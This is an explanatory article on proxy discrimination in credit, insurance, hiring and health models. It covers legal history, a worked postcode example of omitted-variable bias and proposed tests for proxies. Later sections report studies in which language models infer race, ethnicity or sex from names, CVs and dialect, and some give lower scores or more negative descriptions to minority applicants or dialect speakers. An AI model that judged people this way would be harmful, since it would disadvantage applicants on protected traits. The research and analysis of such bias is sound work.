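# Proxy discrimination in AI predictions about individuals

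## What is proxy discrimination in a predictive model?

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment based on a substitute for a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. A lender, insurer, employer or university leaves the characteristic itself out of its decision but relies on another fact that carries much of the same information, such as a postcode or the length of a credit history, and one group is disadvantaged as a result. The practice is older than computers, but it matters more now because many organisations use statistical models that weigh hundreds of facts about each person to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. It can be very hard to tell which of those facts is a substitute for a forbidden one.

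### From past records to a decision

A model that makes predictions about individuals is a formula fitted to records of what happened to other people. Commercial credit models are proprietary, but the US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how Fed staff built their own, following industry practice as closely as they could. They began with a random national sample of 301,536 people with credit records as of June 30, 2003, and had 312 summary facts about each person, such as the age of the oldest account. They then checked the same people's records eighteen months later. Anyone with an account 90 days or more overdue, written off or in collection counted as "bad". Anyone who had paid on time, or had been late only once and by no more than 30 days, counted as "good". The staff excluded people who fell between these groups and people whose files had too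 little information to score, which left 200,437 people for building the model.

A program fitted the formula mechanically, so nobody needed a theory of why an old account goes with good repayment. The program divided each of the 312 facts into ranges, such as an oldest account of three years or less and one of four years or more. It kept a division only where the people on either side had repaid at significantly different rates. It then added facts to the formula one at a time, according to how much they improved the prediction. The resulting weights, applied to a new person's record, add up to a score that estimates how likely that person is to turn out "bad".

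A score can't be used to make a decision until someone sets a cut-off, which is a business choice. A lender that can tolerate more losses moves the cut-off and approves more people, though their scores stay the same.

A person's profile is the set of recorded facts about them, and each fact is a feature. The target is the outcome that the model predicts, here a serious delinquency within eighteen months. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. For US lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. A model is blind to a protected attribute if its builders do not include it as a feature. American credit scores are blind to race and sex, partly because the law requires it and partly because the credit bureaus' files do not contain this information. The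 Federal Reserve therefore had to match its sample with Social Security records to compare the scores of Black and white Americans.

Lenders make their models blind to protected attributes mainly to avoid disparate treatment, one of the two kinds of discrimination that American law recognises. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, and its European counterpart is direct discrimination. The other kind, disparate impact, means that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Its European counterpart is indirect discrimination. A blind model can clearly have a disparate impact. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on finding proxies in lending data, points out that it is debatable whether a blind model can also amount to disparate treatment, because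 features such as ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as the attribute itself.

### Neutral criteria before machine learning

The best-known American proxy for race is the neighbourhood. Redlining is the refusal to lend or insure in particular districts. The maps of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which marked Black districts in red, probably get more of the blame for it than they deserve. The Corporation was a federal agency of the 1930s that refinanced the mortgages of households in trouble. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) summarises a study of more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The Corporation had made 90 percent of its loans before it began the maps, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The Federal Housing Administration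 (FHA), founded in 1934 to insure private mortgages, shut them out. The researchers found 25 Black households in Baltimore with FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds with loans from the Corporation.

Appraisers for the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) rated neighbourhoods on eight features worth 100 points in all, according to *The Federal Housing Administration*, from the online history "perpetual and binding forever". Economic stability made up 40 points and protection from "adverse influences" 20, and the adverse influences included "inharmonious racial groups". The FHA's *Underwriting Manual* (1938) also recommended deeds that barred occupancy "except by the race for which they are intended". The manual was open about race. Later lenders inherited its use of a points system for places, which judged people by their neighbourhood whatever their own income or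 record.

After state and federal laws banned racial criteria in lending and insurance, many firms kept avoiding the same areas but stopped citing race. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) describe banks and insurers that refused to serve mostly Black areas and gave other reasons in public. Studies they cite found that insurers' redlining did not match the actual riskiness of the areas. Employers adopted similar practices. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court case that created the doctrine of disparate impact, concerned a company that introduced aptitude tests on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect.

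By the late 1970s, automated credit scoring systems were using applicants' neighbourhoods. The Justice Department (1980) reported a settlement that barred the retailer Ward from using ZIP codes or similar geographic factors to judge applications. *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, concerned Amoco's computer system, which scored applicants for a petrol card on 38 factors, approved everyone who reached the pass mark and refused the rest. One factor was Amoco's experience of late payment in the applicant's ZIP code, rated from 1 (worst) to 5. Mrs Cherry, a white woman, lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta rated 1. Nobody disputed that she would have got the card if the rating had been 3 and everything else the same.

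Cherry lost the case. The judge accepted that a ZIP code could track race so closely as to become a "mere substitute for consideration of the applicant's race", but found no such pattern in Atlanta, where 60 percent of the people in the low-rated areas were white. That figure bears on how well a low rating identifies Black applicants, but not on how many of them low ratings affect. On the latter point, the judge accepted that close to 70 percent of the area's Black population lived in the mostly non-white ZIP codes, all of which Amoco rated low. Cherry's statistics, which compared rejection rates with census data, did not persuade the court. She presumably had no better data, because the law that banned discrimination also barred Amoco from asking applicants their race.

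Credit scores built only on credit records contain no geographic information, and the Federal Reserve concluded in 2007 that their features did not act as proxies for race or sex to any substantial degree. However, the length of a person's credit history did act partly as a proxy for age. Unexpectedly, this raised young people's scores somewhat and lowered older people's scores slightly.

### What large profiles change

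Anyone could read through Amoco's 38 factors and spot the ZIP code. Review gets much harder when the proxy may be a combination of features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* repeats a useful distinction between simple proxies, which are single features linked to a protected attribute, and complex proxies, in which several features carry the information together. Amoco's 38 factors make 703 possible pairs. The Federal Reserve's 312 features make 48,516 pairs and about five million triples, too many for a compliance department to read.

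A model can discriminate by proxy without anyone choosing the proxy. Machine-learning methods search the data for whatever helps predict the target, without starting from a human hunch about causes. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, so membership predicts claims, and the insurer ends up pricing genetic risk even though it only asked for a model that kept claims low. Its staff may not know that the model uses group membership or, if they do, why membership predicts claims.

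They argue that this is "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait holds predictive information that no permitted feature captures more directly, and that removing the obvious proxies makes the model rely on obscure ones instead. Some traits, however, predict an outcome only because they correlate with something measurable, such as having a college degree. In those cases, richer data that includes the degree itself can make a model rely less on group membership.

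### Three uses of the word "proxy"

Writers on this subject use "proxy" for three different things, and arguments go wrong when they slide between them.

A proxy usually means a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, as a ZIP code may for race. Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" more narrowly, only for practices that are useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of their link with the protected group. A feature that is more common in one group may have a disparate impact, but it is not a proxy by their definition if it would predict just as well without that difference.

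A target can also be a proxy for what an organisation wants to know. Nobody records creditworthiness, so the Federal Reserve used accounts 90 days overdue. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an employer that wants "good" employees and measures this by how rarely they are late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that measure puts them at a disadvantage even where they do the job better in other respects. A British medical school had a worse form of the problem in the 1980s, when it built a program to sort applications using its own past admissions as examples. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. The *British Medical Journal* wrote that it was "not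 introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Removing suspicious features does not fix this kind of problem, because it lies in the outcome that the model reproduces.

Lawyers also use "proxy" for a criterion chosen deliberately to target a group. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of a company that uses postal codes to hide that it is rejecting applicants of a certain ethnicity, a practice known as masking. Accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common, but nearly everyone agrees that the deliberate kind counts as discrimination. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that concludes the Act does not, accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral trait in the belief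 that the trait tracks a protected one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General treats neutral criteria as unlawful where the aim is to "advantage or disadvantage" people by protected characteristics, which also covers criteria meant to help a group that has done badly in the past.

### Whether an accurate prediction can discriminate

Some people see no problem with a model that predicts well if nobody intended to discriminate. The FTC (2007), the US consumer-protection agency, came close to this position in a study of the credit-based scores that car insurers use to set premiums. Black and Hispanic drivers had lower scores on average and so probably paid more. But the scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, and the agency estimated their effect as a stand-in for group membership at only 1.1 percent for African Americans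 and 0.7 percent for Hispanics. It also tried and failed to build a score that predicted as well with a smaller racial gap. It suggested that accurate scores might even help risky drivers by making insurers willing to cover them, though it had little data on the size of that benefit. The commissioners approved the study by four votes to one.

Consumer groups were furious. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the agency of playing down the racial impact, "the primary question asked by Congress". The groups also doubted the statistics, arguing that other factors might explain the link between scores and claims. Their larger objection applies even if the link is real, because people's records reflect how institutions treated them and their parents. In the *Griggs* case, the Supreme Court observed that unequal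 schooling could explain the racial gap in test results. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, presents disparate impact partly as an attempt to make up for such injustices. On this view, if a family could not get an insured mortgage in Baltimore in 1938, its grandchildren may really be worse credit risks today, and a lender that prices that risk correctly extends the effects of the original refusal.

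How far accuracy can justify a model's predictions depends first on what the model predicts. Even if the medical school's program had matched the old selectors' decisions perfectly, it would have been no fairer than they were. Insurance claims are harder to dismiss as a target because they record money that was actually paid out. But Prince and Schwarcz argue that some laws forbid discrimination even when it is rational. For example, a genetic test can predict cancer, but US health insurers may not use the result. The Office of Legal Counsel would answer that a legislature explicitly banned the use of genetic information, whereas a lender that considers only neutral qualities has done nothing the statute prohibits. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a ban on using a trait also covers other facts that reveal it.

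## How can a model use an attribute it was never given?

A lender can delete the column that records race or sex and still produce scores that depend on race or sex. The following example shows how this happens, using an invented lender with only one feature and numbers small enough to check by hand.

### Two postcodes

The lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The default rate was 5% in group A and 15% in group B. Postcode 0 holds 400 As and 100 Bs, and postcode 1 holds 100 As and 400 Bs. Where people live has no effect on whether they repay, so each group's default rate is the same in both postcodes.

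The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone. The model can learn only how often people in each postcode defaulted. In postcode 1, 5 people from group A and 60 from group B defaulted, or 65 out of 500 (13%). In postcode 0, 20 people from group A and 15 from group B defaulted, or 35 out of 500 (7%).

| Postcode | Group | People | Defaults | True rate for the group | Blind model's score |
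|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 400 | 20 | 5% | 7% |
| 0 | B | 100 | 15 | 15% | 7% |
| 1 | A | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | B | 400 | 60 | 15% | 13% |

The model adds six percentage points to the predicted default risk of anyone in postcode 1, although moving house would not change anybody's chance of repaying. Someone in group A who lives there scores 13%, against a true default rate of 5% for the group, because most people in that postcode are in group B. Someone in group B who lives in postcode 0 scores 7%, less than half of group B's true rate. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 10%, it turns away 400 of the 500 people in group B and 100 of the 500 in group A.

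Whether the Bs are worse off overall depends on which model you compare against. Their average score is 11.8%, and the As' is 8.2%. A model with no features would give everyone 10%, so using the postcode raises the Bs' average score by 1.8 points. But a model that still had the group column would score every B at 15% and every A at 5%. Compared with that model, the blind one favours the Bs, lowering their average score by 3.2 points and raising the As' by the same amount.

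### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians have a general name for what happened to the postcode: omitted-variable bias. Suppose the chance of default follows

default = a + b·w + g·z

Here w is a feature (1 for people in postcode 1, otherwise 0) and z is the protected attribute (1 for Bs, 0 for As). The weight b is what the feature contributes by itself, and g is what the attribute adds when the feature stays the same. Suppose also that the attribute goes along with the feature, so that on average z = c + d·w. The number d is how much z rises for each unit of w. A model without z has only w to work with, and substituting the second line into the first gives what it will learn:

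default = (a + g·c) + (b + g·d)·w

So the blind model adds g times d to the weight of w. In the example, b is zero, g is 10 points, and d is 0.6, because Bs make up 80% of postcode 1 and 20% of postcode 0. The model therefore gives the postcode a weight of 10 × 0.6 = 6 points.

If the postcode had also had a small effect of its own, say two points because a factory there had closed, the blind model would have learned a weight of eight. You couldn't tell from the model alone that two of those points came from the factory and six from the group. To separate them, someone has to put the group column back, refit the model and see how much the weight changes. The FTC's staff described this effect in their study of car insurance scores, and according to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), a series of later papers took the same view. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic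 Pricing*, call proxy discrimination a special case of omitted-variable bias.

There is another way to read the formula, which I find [sic] easier to carry over to large profiles.

The blind model's score equals a + b·w + g times the share of Bs among people with that feature. It scores everyone in postcode 1 as if they were 80% a B, which gives 5% plus 80% of ten points, or 13%. With hundreds of features, the model adds g times the best guess at z that the whole profile allows, provided that the attribute adds the same amount for everybody.

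The leak is zero if either d or g is zero. If d is zero, the profile gives no information about the group. If g is zero, the group doesn't help predict the outcome once the rest of the profile is known, and g can change with the data. Suppose the Bs default more often only because they have less in savings. If the lender records savings, g falls to zero and the postcode's six-point effect disappears. This is the reasoning behind Prince and Schwarcz's view that richer data can sometimes reduce reliance on group membership. But if no permitted feature measures a genetic risk, g stays large whatever else the insurer collects.

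### Simple and complex proxies

Some features reveal the attribute on their own, though they can do so for only some members of a group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a paper on European discrimination law, includes an example from the Adult dataset, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder. It lists 19,715 men and one woman as "husband", and 2,328 women and three men as "wife". From that column, a model can infer the sex of about 45% of the people almost perfectly, even without a column for sex. For the rest, the column is a much weaker clue.

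Complex proxies need several features. The same paper describes a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Having attended the school reveals little about a person's sex, and neither does being over a certain age, but anyone who attended the school and is over that age is a man.

Many weak clues to a person's group can also add up to a strong one. Suppose a profile contains yes-or-no facts, each true of 55% of Bs and 45% of As, and otherwise unrelated to one another. A guess based on one fact is right 55% of the time. Counting up 50 facts raises this to about 76%, and 200 facts to about 92%. Accuracy rises more slowly with real features because the information in them overlaps. Still, a reviewer who checked the 200 features one at a time would see no cause for concern in any of them.

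Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, searched real data for combinations of features that act as proxies for race. They trained a linear model to predict the violent crime rate of 1,994 American communities from 90 features, after removing the variables that measured race directly. The best single feature had a squared correlation of 0.73 with the communities' racial make-up, where 1 is a perfect match, and a weighted combination of 58 features reached 0.85. They then used records of 290,085 people to imitate a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, which had only eight inputs. They found only weak proxies for race in this model, and much of the association came from one input, gang membership. The number of features is probably not the whole reason for the difference, since averages for whole communities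 tend to correlate more strongly than facts about individuals.

The crime model's predictions were also more closely associated with race (0.65) than the crime rates themselves were (0.48), which Yeom and his co-authors describe as amplified bias. That interpretation needs some care, because the measure rises whenever a prediction leaves out the random variation in the outcome. In the postcode example, the association with group is about 0.03 for the defaults and 0.36 for the scores, even though the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points in the defaults to 3.6 in the scores.

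### Why deleting the obvious feature is not enough

The invented lender might also know whether each applicant has a prepaid phone. This is true of 70% of Bs and 30% of As in both postcodes and, like the postcode, has no effect on repayment. A linear model with both features gives the postcode a weight of 5.3 points and the phone 2.7. If a compliance officer deletes the postcode and the model is refitted, the phone's weight rises to 4.0. The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 4.3 points to 1.6, so the deletion helps, but the model now relies more on a feature that looked minor before.

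How weight shifts between related features depends on the method used to fit the model. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* describes two features that are nearly copies of each other. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, can give each a weight of 0.5, and if the modeller removes one, the other gets a weight of 1. Lasso regression, which pushes weights to exactly zero, may drop either feature, almost arbitrarily. An auditor who sees a weight of zero on a suspicious feature therefore can't conclude that the model has stopped using the information it carries.

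Deleting features from a large profile may achieve very little. When Yeom and colleagues set aside any one feature of the crime model as legitimate, they still found proxies nearly as strong among the others. *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (Cofone, 2019) calls this the "endless line of proxies" objection to rules that try to prevent discrimination by withholding information. Cofone proposes altering the training data instead of blocking parts of it.

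### When the target carries the bias

So far the records have been right about who defaulted. Suppose instead that As and Bs really default equally often, at 5%, but the lender's collectors give As time to catch up but write off Bs' loans at the first missed payment. The records still show 5% and 15%, so the blind model learns the same 7% and 13% and passes any test against those records. But now the whole difference between the groups is an error. Because the model uses postcode, it overestimates As' risk by 2 percentage points and Bs' by 8. Without a feature linked to group, it would have scored everyone at 10%, overestimating both groups' risk by 5 points.

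Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the combination of biased outcomes and strong proxies on seven datasets. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones and varied how well the features revealed the group. They left the test data unchanged to measure the harm. The combination could do far more harm than having too few people from a group in the training data, a problem that gets much of the attention.

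The best-known real case is commercial software used in American hospitals to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software was not given patients' race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

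The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, partly because of unequal access to care, so Black patients' lower costs made them look healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

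The researchers then worked with the software's maker to change what it predicted. A version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Deleting suspicious features would probably have done little here, because the software was predicting the wrong outcome. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the maker's parent company, about the findings.

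Police records can be misleading in a similar way. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average crime rate. Police patrol it more than other neighbourhoods, so they record more crime there. A model that predicts recorded crime will rate the neighbourhood as dangerous.

### Names, prose and dialect

A compliance officer can delete a column of data, but much of what employers and landlords know about people is in prose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can infer a great deal about a writer from such text. Staab and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this. According to *SPARC* (2026), a paper on transcribed speech, they used 520 real Reddit profiles hand-labelled with eight personal attributes. They showed that language models could infer such facts without having memorised the posts. *Beyond PII* (2025) lists location, age, income and sex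 among the attributes models can infer from text.

Names are the easiest clue. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave six models the names and counties of voters in Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register. He compared the models with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard American method, which combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the area. In Florida, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the race of 83.8% of voters, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The difference was larger for Black voters, at 81.7% against 48.8%.

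Half of the overall gain came from first names, which BISG doesn't use. Gemini's accuracy fell to 76.0% without them but only to 82.8% without the county. The sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, which makes BISG look worse than it does on the general population. Results also depend on how much names reveal in each place. Gemini correctly classified 64.3% of voters across seven Lebanese religious sects, including almost every Armenian Orthodox voter but few Roman Catholics.

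Employers often remove names from CVs to hide applicants' backgrounds. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether models could still infer background from the rest of the CV. They wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 620 versions of them, varying only a closing section on community work, activities and interests. Every version listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with subtle cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69%.

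A model that can infer a person's background may not act on it. In the terms of the formula, prose gives a large d, but how large g is remains an open question. When Chen and Xiao had models score CVs out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, so their shortlists could not show a difference. But *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which used 4,100 anonymised CVs for Singapore, found that outcomes favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Languages were enough for models to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender.

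Test design may explain some of the disagreement. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs and forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever candidate came first. One minority comparison in that test produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. Once ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of the pairs as ties.

When tests leave the names in, the results depend heavily on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 14 models screen CVs that differed only in the name. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Later models favoured names associated with minorities, then moved towards neutral. The researchers hypothesise that developers' later training changed the models' behaviour.

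A small average bias can also hide large differences in individual cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no bias on average when models had a clear job description, but one model, Nemotron, gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote nearly a million CV summaries. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism shifted slightly, mostly at the extremes.

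Dialect is harder to remove from text than a name, and the evidence of bias based on dialect is more consistent. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English, and compared how likely the models were to follow each with particular adjectives. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models were fairly positive about African Americans when the text stated race openly and negative when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback.

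Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the method with ten open-weight models, using 260 sets of sentences and adjectives describing tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has the prestige of formal education, did better than Standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. So the models were responding to prestige as well as to race. The study measured word probabilities, not housing decisions. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them.

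Models also guess attributes wrongly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts whose writers' recorded ages ran against stereotype, and the models misjudged those ages. Three texts are too few to give an error rate. A wrong guess can still affect a decision about someone outside the group, like the A in postcode 1 whose score reflects the neighbours' defaults.

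## When does a correlated feature count as a proxy?

If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, any model that predicts it accurately will give the groups different scores. Almost every useful feature therefore correlates with some protected attribute, and treating all of them as proxies would leave lenders and employers with very little information to use. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) that, given enough features, one can expect to predict any protected class from the combined inputs, so banning whatever reveals group membership would rule out most machine-learned models.

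Anyone who wants to forbid proxies therefore needs a test that separates them from features that merely correlate. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed quite a few such tests, which give different answers even on whether the invented lender's postcode is a proxy.

### How much the feature reveals

The simplest approach is to measure proxy capacity, which is how well someone could infer the attribute from the feature. In the example, guessing "B" for everyone in postcode 1 and "A" for everyone in postcode 0 is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

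Mutual information is a more general measure. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, counted in bits:

I = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of group and postcode. Two combinations contain 40% of the people each and two contain 10% each, whereas each would contain 25% if group and postcode were unrelated. The mutual information is therefore I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), which is 0.278 bits. With two equal groups, the maximum is 1 bit.

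Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, proposes turning this measure into law. Courts would presume discrimination if the mutual information between a model's decisions and a protected attribute exceeded a ceiling, for example 0.1 bits. Swisher's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, the same proportions as in the postcode table. The invented lender refuses everyone who scores above 10%, which means everyone in postcode 1, so its decisions also carry 0.278 bits of information about the protected attribute, which exceeds the ceiling.

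Swisher's test applies to the whole model's decisions, so a plaintiff would not have to work out which of a hundred features caused the disparity. But the result depends on the cut-off. If the lender raised the cut-off to 15%, it would approve everyone and the mutual information would fall to zero, although the scores would still be 7% and 13%.

A ceiling of 0.1 bits is also rather lenient. If a tool approves 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large one, its decisions carry only 0.03 bits of information about group membership. Yet the tool would fail the four-fifths rule, under which American employment regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

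Small groups are a further difficulty. Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants, and a model refuses 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. The model's decisions carry only 0.035 bits of information about group membership, because there is so little uncertainty about who belongs to a rare group. Swisher suggests dividing this by the most information any classification could carry about the attribute, which here is 0.194 bits. The result is 18%, well over a ceiling of 10%.

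An average can also miss a feature that reveals a lot about a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a test for this. Its author, Nirek Sharma, works for the lending platform Upstart, which paid for the research and has patent applications pending on the method. The user divides a feature's values into regions, finds the region where the group's share is highest, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold T:

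T = B·p / (1 − p + B·p)

Here p is the group's share of the whole population. B is a Bayes factor, a measure of the strength of evidence. It is how many times more likely members of the group are to fall in the region than other people. For B = 19, T is 0.95 when the group makes up half the population, 0.37 when it makes up 3%, and 0.99 when it makes up 80%. A fixed threshold of 95% would treat groups much less equally, because it would require a Bayes factor of about 614 to flag a feature for the 3% group but only 4.75 for the 80% group.

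In the example, 80% of Bs live in postcode 1 and 20% of As do, so the Bayes factor is 4. Bs make up 80% of the residents there, which is below the 95% threshold, so the postcode passes. But Sharma also runs the test with B = 3, a conventional level for evidence worth reporting. The threshold then drops to 75%, and the postcode fails. Sharma suggests setting B by reference to features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, but leaves the choice to each organisation, so a lender can choose the standard by which it will be judged.

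The case for looking at regions is stronger than the case for any particular B. Sharma simulated three features whose most revealing regions were equally strong, at B = 19. One rose smoothly with group membership, one had a single pocket in the middle of its range, and one was a yes-or-no fact true of 1% of people. The estimated share in the most revealing region was similar for all three (0.81, 0.78 and 0.74), though each fell short of the true 0.83. By contrast, mutual information was more than twenty times higher for the smooth feature than for the rare fact, and ordinary correlation was almost zero for the feature with the pocket.

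In the census data that includes the "husband" column, being born in the United States also had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam did. Yet only 1% of US-born people were in that group, compared with 98% of those born in China.

Sharma's test covers one feature at a time, so several features can each pass but together reveal the group. To catch such combinations, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* suggests training a second model, of the same type as the one that makes the decisions, to predict the attribute from a set of features. A different type of model may miss patterns that the decision model can find.

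Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a proxy if, in some context, its value lets you deduce the attribute with certainty. They use German credit records in which no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car. Among single applicants in these data, then, borrowing for a car implies being a man. The explanation for the model's approval of one male applicant consisted of his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status, and in these data that explanation can only apply to men. The definition catches a link that overall averages would miss, but here it relies on a pattern that surely doesn't hold outside the dataset. The postcode is not a proxy under this definition, because 100 Bs live in postcode 0.

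### Why the feature predicts

Prince and Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy if it is useful "at least in part" because of its link with the protected group. We can check this by refitting the model with the group column put back. The postcode's weight then falls from six points to zero, so the postcode is entirely a proxy, even though it passes Sharma's test at B = 19.

The same feature can be a proxy for one attribute and not for another. Suppose a life insurer's model charges higher premiums to members of a Facebook group about BRCA testing for African Americans. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk because it would stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even if the higher premiums fell mostly on Black applicants, because it would predict claims just as well after the model took race into account.

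A lot depends on the words "at least in part". In the version of the example with the closed factory, the postcode keeps two of its eight points after the refit. It therefore counts as a proxy if we require only some of its usefulness to come from the group, but not if we require all of it to.

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Hellman (2025) reads Prince and Schwarcz in the stricter way. She objects that their account would not count real ZIP codes as proxies, because ZIP codes predict repayment largely through wealth and income and would still do so after a lender controlled for race. This is a good argument against the strict reading, but it has much less force against the definition as Prince and Schwarcz wrote it, which would count a ZIP code that owes any of its usefulness to race. The looser reading could count too many features, because almost any correlated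 feature will lose a little weight when the attribute is added back to the model, and someone has to decide how much loss makes a feature a proxy.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* attributes the strict version to the Federal Reserve: a feature is a proxy only if its association with the outcome runs entirely through the attribute. Sharma objects that this makes proxy status depend on the target, so the same feature could be a proxy in a model of defaults but not in a model of fraud. That dependence is a drawback for a compliance department that wants a single list of suspicious features, but it seems right if the worry is what a particular prediction is actually measuring.

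Refitting a model with the protected trait included can also mislead us about why a feature is predictive. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* describes a hiring model that uses the vocabulary in application letters. Suppose that education improves people's vocabulary and makes them less likely to be religious. The model would then disadvantage religious applicants. On Prince and Schwarcz's view, this is not proxy discrimination, because vocabulary is useful for tracking education. But if the employer refitted the model with religion included, the weight on vocabulary would shrink, because religion is another clue to education. Judged by the refit alone, vocabulary would look like a partial proxy for religion.

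### Whether the model uses it

A feature can have proxy capacity without affecting the result. A photo of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a face-recognition system does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* therefore distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy use is easy to check for a single feature by changing only that feature and seeing whether the prediction changes. For example, changing an applicant's postcode from 0 to 1 raises the score from 7% to 13% and turns an approval into a refusal.

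Datta and colleagues combine the two ideas by searching inside a model for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also affects the output. To show why this is necessary, they imagine banks that use ZIP codes to decide on home loans. One lends in the mainly white areas. Another lends in a mixture of areas, perhaps the suburbs, that has no association with race. Both banks use ZIP code, which reveals race, but only the first calculates something associated with race.

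A bank could favour white areas and hide this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. Its offers would then no longer correlate with race, so Swisher's test would find nothing, even though the code would still contain the calculation that picks out the white areas. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of natural requirements for proxy use, so an investigator needs to see the program.

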